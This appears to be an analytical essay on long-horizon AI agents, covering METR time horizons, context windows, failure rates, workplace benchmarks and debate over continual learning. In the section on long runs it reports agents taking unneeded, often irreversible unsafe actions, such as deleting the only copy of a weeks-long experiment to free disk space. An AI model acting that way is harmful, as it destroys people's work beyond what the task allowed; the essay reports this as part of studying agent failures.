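METR's earlier set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. They also found that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about 7 months for the period from 2019 to 2025.

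The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and estimated the others. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the number literally.

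Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data with different assumptions about these times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same were true of the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

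The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks barely got harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects how to interpret growth in earlier years, because the best models passed 30 minutes before March 2025, and above that length difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

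### Longer tasks in the same window

The table compares time horizons with context windows:

| METR's estimate | Model | 50% time horizon | Context window in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 272,000 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | 200,000 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 1 million |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | About 1 million |

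Claude Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's horizon with a smaller window, which is good evidence that longer tasks don't require a larger window. The step to Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret, because its window was five times as large and the model also improved in other ways.

Leading models' windows have stayed at about a million tokens since then, while the measured horizon has more than doubled. But the new figure of 27 hours is well within the uncertainty of the old one, and it comes from different tasks. The growth over the whole period since March 2025 is far too large for uncertainty or a change of tasks to explain.

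The trend therefore suggests that window size was not the main limit on agents. Context could still have been an obstacle, because agents may have become better at working within the same window.

Models can use more of their existing context window, as GPT-5.5 did when it doubled GPT-5.4's score on MRCR, a test of long-context retrieval. If this made longer tasks possible, context had been limiting autonomy, and models overcame that limit without larger windows.

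Harnesses have also improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 scored higher on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar games, when the harness retained the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. The model was the same, so the gain came from how the harness handled the model's history. METR chooses a harness for each model it tests, so its time horizons measure the model and harness together.

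METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where much of an agent's progress is saved in files and survives compaction. Time horizons might have grown more slowly on tasks where progress exists only in the context window.

### Human hours are not tokens

A more basic problem is that a 27-hour task may not require much more than one window. If the agent in the earlier example, which adds 2,500 tokens every 30 seconds, worked five times as fast as a person, it would finish the task in 5.4 hours and produce 1.6 million tokens of history, enough to fill one window and part of a second. At ten times human speed, it would produce about 810,000 tokens and never need to compact its history.

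According to METR, agents are fast partly because they take fewer actions than people. They often write code in one go and have to look up fewer things. Newer models may be even more efficient. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Time per task doesn't directly measure token use, but a model that reaches the same result in fewer steps fills its context window more slowly.

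So the growth of the time horizon to 27 hours may not have tested whether agents can work through dozens of compactions. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 270 human hours in a year. In the example, an agent working at five times human speed would fill 16 windows on a task that long, unless agents also needed fewer tokens per hour of human work.

To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same model on the same long tasks with different window sizes. The closest evidence is Salle and colleagues' finding that compacting earlier made no measurable difference to two newer models, though it may have hurt an older one.

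### Whether the risk of failure is constant

A horizon at 50% success says little about when an agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate this. Ord found that METR's early data fitted a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of human time. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life:

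success rate = 0.5^(t / h)

The 80% horizon is the task length t that solves 0.5^(t / h) = 0.8, where h is the 50% horizon. This gives t = 0.322 × h, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours.

The constant rate turned out to be wrong. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew it after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more general formula to METR's data:

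success rate = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

If k is 1, the risk of failing is constant. Below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton found values clustered around 0.6, and significantly below 1 for every model. The table applies both formulas to a 27-hour horizon:

| Success rate | Task length, constant risk (k = 1) | Task length, falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
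| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 25% | 54 hours | 86 hours |

With k at 0.6, agents are less reliable on short tasks and more reliable on very long ones than Ord first thought. The 99% horizon is especially uncertain. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

A falling risk of failure seems to be evidence against the view that agents fail mainly because their context fills up. Context rot and repeated summaries should make later steps riskier, which would push k above 1. The people METR timed had a k of about 0.37, so by this measure their success rate falls more slowly on very long tasks than that of an agent with the same time horizon.

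But k can be below 1 even if the risk within each task never falls. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of one kind of one-hour task and 10% of another. With equal numbers of each, its average is 50%. If the risk within each kind is constant, it will succeed at 81% and 1% of the two-hour versions, for an average of 41%, whereas a single constant rate would predict 25%. Near its horizon, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed at most tasks, which suggests that tasks do differ this much. Such a mixture could hide a risk that rises as the context fills.

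### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures success on work that the company's researchers actually hand to agents. The share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose as follows:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents improved by about as many percentage points on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones, which would be unexpected if they were approaching a ceiling at that length. However, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

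These figures allow a rough test of the constant failure rate on newer data. If the rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones. The actual figure was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. The risk of failure per hour therefore seems to be lower on longer tasks here too, although researchers may also choose more carefully which long tasks to delegate.

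Agents look much less capable by OpenAI's measure than by METR's. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve of Hamilton's type through the October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes. Two points are a weak basis for such a long extrapolation, but Naam (2026) reaches a similar 80% horizon of about 12 minutes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long for comparable models, and concludes that they greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

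Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's two hours are presumably for a researcher who already knows the code. The same task might take a newcomer a day. Some of the tasks at OpenAI may also have been impossible, since research often involves trying things that do not work. Naam's comparison also converts scores from a general benchmark index into time horizons, which is another source of error.

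The rest of the gap probably arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. An agent that lacks unwritten knowledge has a different kind of context problem, because the information was never in its window.

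Success also depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex tasks on inference code, which runs finished models for users. The context window was evidently large enough for the monitoring tasks, but a window of the same size did not ensure success on inference code. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

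### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

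GPT-6 Astra's window is slightly larger than Claude Fable 5.2's, so window size cannot explain why one model scored twice as high as the other. Better use of the window might explain the gap, as might many other differences between the models. The score also does not show why agents failed at the remaining 59% of projects.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

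Most of the weaknesses Epoch describes look like poor judgement. Models reused existing ideas and stopped at their first attempts. They also chose their own output over better work by people, which is hard to attribute to forgetting if both texts were in their context. Their difficulty in picking out the key findings is more ambiguous, because a model might overlook a result in a long history or fail to recognise its importance, and the finished report would look the same either way.

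Models seem to have a similar weakness on METR's tasks that are harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An argument usually fits easily in a context window, so lack of space is unlikely to explain that result.

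### What goes wrong in long runs

A record of an agent's steps can show why it failed, which its finished work rarely does. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can fail to use information as well as lose it. Even with the record, one has to distinguish these problems, which look alike. If an agent exceeds a budget because its summary dropped the limit, better memory would help. If the limit was still in its context, the agent needed to attend to it more closely.

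*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs on software, command-line and scientific tasks. People marked the step where each run first went wrong. Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and command-line runs by type and judged whether each was a new error or the result of an earlier one.

Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45.1% of the mistakes, and planning errors another 24.0%. The eight other types, which include memory and reasoning errors, made up less than a third. But frequency is a poor guide to what causes failure, because only 35% of the faulty actions were new errors, compared with 69% of reasoning errors and 74% of memory errors.

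Reasoning and planning errors were the most common first mistake, accounting for 46% of the runs that went wrong. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs with a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the first one. In software tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In command-line tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference must come from hard tasks producing many errors in a row, so the figures overstate how much one mistake causes the next.

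Feedback from the environment greatly helped agents recover from errors. In software tasks, agents failed to catch the error through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistake. In command-line tasks, they usually noticed the error but succeeded only 19% of the time. Even an agent with perfect memory would need some way to find out that its work was wrong.

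However, these runs averaged only about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. At 2,500 tokens a step, 30 steps would fill less than a tenth of a million-token window, so lost context would probably cause few failures in runs that short.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* varied the length of tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. It measured length by the smallest number of actions that could complete the task, so an agent's wasted actions did not make a task count as longer. Across more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, planning failures and memory failures, such as forgetting constraints, came to dominate as tasks grew longer.

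The two studies are compatible if memory errors are uncommon in short runs and increase with length. Their methods also differ, since Rahman and colleagues put each mistake into one category, while *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* allowed several causes per failed run. Two of the seven categories in the latter study concern memory. A language model assigned the causes in that study, and the researchers checked its labels against experts' labels on 40 runs. "Forgetting" there can also mean ignoring a constraint still in the window, which a larger window would not fix.

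Agents can make planning errors before they have much history to forget. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* found that agents made short-sighted choices early on, even in fully predictable environments, and that these choices derailed the rest of the run.

Counting only failed tasks also misses some of the harm agents do. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, including some in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. None was necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. Many came late in a long run, when the context was filling up and the agent deleted files or freed other resources to keep going. In one run that passed, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute.

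## The argument that agents need lasting learning

METR times people who are new to a project, so its measurements leave out what workers gain from experience. In many jobs they gain a lot, because they spend months learning what clients and colleagues want. A language model's parameters stay the same however long it works, so it cannot gain experience in this way. Some researchers expect this to limit agents even if they become excellent at self-contained tasks.

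Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, made this argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). It has four steps:

1. People are useful at work mainly because of what they learn on the job.
2. Summaries and notes can preserve facts, but little of this skill.
3. Deployed models do not update their parameters from their own work.
4. Agents will therefore stall in jobs that depend on such skill, however well they do on bounded tasks.

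Patel did not expect the limit to be permanent. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. But he thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

### Jobs that depend on experience

Patel had probably spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. The tasks were short and text-only, such as making transcripts easier to read or choosing clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten and still hired a person for the transcripts. The bigger problem was that the models never got better, whereas his editors had improved by noticing many small things about what worked with the audience.

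This is one user's experience with models that developers have since replaced. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) made the same complaint about GPT-6, saying it could solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor".

One reply is that a job is a collection of tasks, and developers can train models on each of them. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that data on white-collar tasks is easy enough to collect that companies should automate them within five years, even if AI progress stalls.

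Patel answered in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) with an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said that one could easily train a model to do this. Patel argued that people are valuable precisely because they are easy to train, and that most jobs need skills specific to one company. A developer could spread the cost of a macrophage classifier over many laboratories, but not the cost of learning one company's habits.

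Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that models' inability to learn on the job was not the main obstacle for most useful tasks. In software, he said, models at the time could not match what a person does in three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the problems Patel had using models for his podcast, but that nobody offered this as an easy-to-use feature.

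Evidence since then supports Greenblatt on software, where time horizons have grown many times over without lasting learning. It is less informative about work that benefits from experience. Inexperience could explain some of the agents' failures on OpenAI's research tasks, but those failures have other possible causes.

### Whether notes can hold a skill

Patel illustrates why notes are not enough by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and gives the next student written instructions. No student could play well on the first try, however good the instructions became.

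Patel's example from actual work is weaker. Claude Code often undid an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary written at compaction left out the reason for it. That reason was a fact that a better summary would have kept. His saxophone example better illustrates skill that words cannot convey, but playing the saxophone is a physical skill. He also says only that summaries will be brittle in fields outside software engineering, which is itself mostly text.

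Notes improved later work in Anthropic's tests with a database and with games, but the useful notes recorded things that people can put into words, such as rules and strategies. None of the tests involved a skill such as judging what an audience will enjoy. Patel was still sceptical in June 2026, writing in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that he did not think one could build new skills by passing notes to oneself.

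### Fitting six months into the context

Models seem to pick up tacit skills within a session. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its first suggestions were bad and he rewrote whole paragraphs himself. After about four paragraphs it began to make good ones, but it lost its sense of his style when the session ended. If a context could hold six months of work, a model might never need to change its parameters.

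Patel attributes this view to people who are optimistic about the labs' current approach. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that he doubted models needed to keep learning after deployment (continual learning), but added that nobody knows yet.

The agent in the 400-step example produces 300,000 tokens an hour. Over six months of work, or 125 eight-hour days, it would produce 300 million tokens, enough to fill 300 windows of a million tokens each. Patel notes that the key-value cache of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, grows by 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the cache for six months of work would take up about 98 terabytes. At the 890 bytes per token that DeepSeek reports for V4.1-Flash, it would take up 267 gigabytes, which four large graphics processors could hold.

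Memory requirements alone therefore no longer rule out a context of this size. Using it well is harder, since models often do worse long before a million-token window is full. Amodei told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. Training on contexts of 300 million tokens would need examples of that length, and even million-token documents are scarce.

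Patel suspects Amodei's remark also means that skills learned on short tasks do not fully transfer to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark is about the length of text, so it is weak evidence about whether skills transfer to longer tasks.

### Why new training erases old skills

Training changes a model's parameters, or weights, by showing the model an example, measuring its error, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers do this in large batches before release. Telling a model during a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, explains.

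Updating the weights continually is risky because the same weights serve many skills. A model with only two weights shows the problem:

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Suppose both weights are 1. The old task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and the model gets this right. The new task is to answer 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The model answers 1, so training raises w₁ to 3. It leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ has no effect on the answer when x₂ is 0. The model now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one.

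Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training would find them if it also kept using the old example. Doing the same for a large model means mixing old material into every update, which takes more computation and protects only the skills that the old material covers.

Small losses compound over repeated updates, as they do over repeated summaries. If each update preserved 99.9% of the model's older skills, about 37% would be left after 1,000 updates.

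Keeping the weights fixed also has advantages. Transformer points out that if a model updated itself after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Amodei has suggested that leaving out continual learning might be a way to make AI systems safe.

### Writing a session into the weights

Patel sees more promise in on-policy self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. In this method they are the same model, but the teacher has the history of a long session in its context and the student does not. The training works as follows:

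1. The student attempts a task without the history.
2. The teacher reads the student's attempt and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training shifts the student's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

One way to measure the gap at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which RECAP also uses to train agents to work from summaries:

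gap = sum over possible tokens of s × log₂(s / t)

Here, s is the student's probability for a token and t is the teacher's. Suppose the teacher learned during the session that a team releases its software from the branch "stable". Asked which branch to use, the teacher gives "stable" 95% and "main" 5%, while the student gives "stable" 10% and "main" 90%, a gap of 3.4 bits. If training raises the student's probability for "stable" to 80%, the gap falls to 0.2 bits. Where the session doesn't affect the answer, the two already agree, so the gap is near zero and training changes little.

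Self-distillation gives the model much more to learn from than ordinary reinforcement learning does, because it compares the student and teacher at every token. A reward that only records success or failure carries at most one bit per attempt, even if the agent wrote 10,000 tokens. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning reduced the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Self-distillation also works on tasks without a checkable answer.

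The method can pass on only what the teacher learned in its context, including any mistakes. A false claim in a notes file is easy to find and delete, but one stored in the weights is not. The teacher's guidance also becomes less useful once the student has made an error, because the rest of the attempt builds on that error. In one variant, the teacher rewrites the attempt from the error onwards.

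Patel explains why self-distillation ought to work but reports no test results. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, described its limits in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion on the podcast. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远* (张), a Chinese news report on the discussion, O'Neill said that models start to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates, both with ordinary fine-tuning and with a teacher and self-generated attempts. Reinforcement learning preserves more because it changes the weights less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

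If O'Neill is right, a company could update a model weekly for several years before forgetting became serious, but daily updates would reach the same point within a year or so. Forgetting would also matter less if the company didn't need the abilities the model lost.

Patel also describes a more speculative method, in which a model builds simulations of its work and trains its weights by practising in them. He calls this dreaming, though Anthropic uses the term for reviewing notes between sessions. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, learned in a similar way. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice who had practised for just as long, but it played dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one. A company's clients would be far harder to simulate than an Atari game.

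### Frequent retraining on users' work

Companies already retrain some models on data from their users. The model behind Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from which suggestions they accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. A company with 200 programmers who each saw 500 suggestions a day would contribute only one request in 4,000, so the model can learn what programmers in general accept but gets little data about that company.

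Cursor also updates its coding model, Composer, frequently. According to O'Neill, the company tests a new version every five hours, releases it if it does better on internal tests, and otherwise discards it.

O'Neill expects such cycles to become common. So do the other two researchers in the discussion: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, and Beren Millidge, chief technology officer at Zyphra. 张 reports that they expect developers to go from releasing a model every three months to releasing one every week, then every day, and eventually every hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. Millidge cautioned that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, so developers still have to train new base models.

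Frequent releases may not answer Patel's objection. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, distinguishes releases that feel like continual learning from a model that updates its parameters after noticing how it failed. A model could improve at programming in general every hour and still learn nothing about a particular client. Updating a separate copy for each customer would address this, but each copy would have to learn from far less data, which current training methods do badly.

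Greenblatt considers this a difference of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each experience, but they are improving at both. He also expects developers to make up for inefficient learning by using much more data and computation.

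Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that agents have to keep learning because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind his and Javed's training algorithm. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, so they have a commercial interest in both claims.

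Progress will probably be gradual. In December 2025, Patel predicted that laboratories would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. The Cursor models fit the early form he predicted, since they learn from use but only in one field.

### What forecasters expect now

The shortest prominent forecasts do not depend on solving continual learning first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, that they think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

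Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it historically did, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model implied a less than 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

None of the six forecasting methods in the post's summary treats memory as a separate limit. They extrapolate quantities such as the quality of AI's research judgement, the speed-up that staff report, and the share of research tasks that AI automates. If agents lose time by forgetting, these figures are already lower as a result, and the forecasts assume that forgetting will not stop them from rising. The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), also relied on general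 measures (time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue).

*AI 2027* was an earlier scenario from the same group, and one of its authors gave a reason for this approach in a reply to Patel's 2025 essay. The author agreed with most of the essay but gave even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did. The author argued that methods that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would instead arrive later in the same year that AI became able to do most of the coding in AI research. In *AI 2027*, developers fine-tune a model on its own work every week, and later every day, until a better method replaces this.

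Patel has since largely adopted this view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He still believes that models' poor ability to learn holds them back in most jobs. But he now thinks agents can speed up AI research without lasting learning because the field, like mathematics, contains many well-defined problems with checkable results. Better AI would then solve the learning problem.

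The dispute is now largely about whether AI research itself needs the kind of skill that current agents cannot build up. O'Neill worries that further progress may need a fundamentally new method, which today's AI may be unable to invent. Schulman expects choosing the right goals to remain a human task the longest, but he predicts that AI will surpass top experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three to four years.

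Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more cautious about AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. They had leading agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will.

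Kapoor and colleagues do not attribute this gap to memory. Lack of experience could contribute to it, since open-ended work often depends on judgement that researchers build up over years. But a model with all the relevant information in its context can also write a bad paper because it reasons badly or stops too early.

Forecasters still disagree widely on dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

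### Observations that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to give an agent with fixed weights and a notes file the same job as a newly hired person for six months, such as editing videos for one channel. Graders would score the work of both every month without knowing whose it was. If the agent stopped improving after a few weeks while the person kept getting better, that would support Patel's argument. If the agent kept pace, notes would be enough for that job. Adding a second agent without notes would show how much the notes contributed.

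Some existing experiments come close to testing this argument. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, describes AI managers running a real café and shop, handling staff, suppliers and government paperwork. To test the argument, such a project would have to report whether the managers make fewer mistakes in the sixth month than in the first, with the same model throughout.

Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, since people do this much faster than current models. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, in 2027. This would be relevant only if the AI needed about as much playing time as a person. If it needed thousands of hours, the result would confirm that AI can make up for slow learning with extensive practice, which real jobs usually don't allow.

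A continual learning method succeeds if a model can go through hundreds of updates from one customer's work, get better at that work, and still score as well as before on everything else. Judging by O'Neill's account, current methods do not meet this standard.

AI research may provide the earliest evidence on whether agents need lasting learning. If a leading company could replace its researchers with agents whose weights never change, as Lifland and colleagues think likely in 2027, lasting learning would not be necessary for the job that matters most to their forecast. If companies still needed people to choose goals and judge results, those people might have either more experience or better reasoning than the agents. Comparing new recruits with long-serving researchers would help distinguish the two explanations. If the recruits made these decisions just as well, lack of experience on the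 job would probably not explain the agents' failure.
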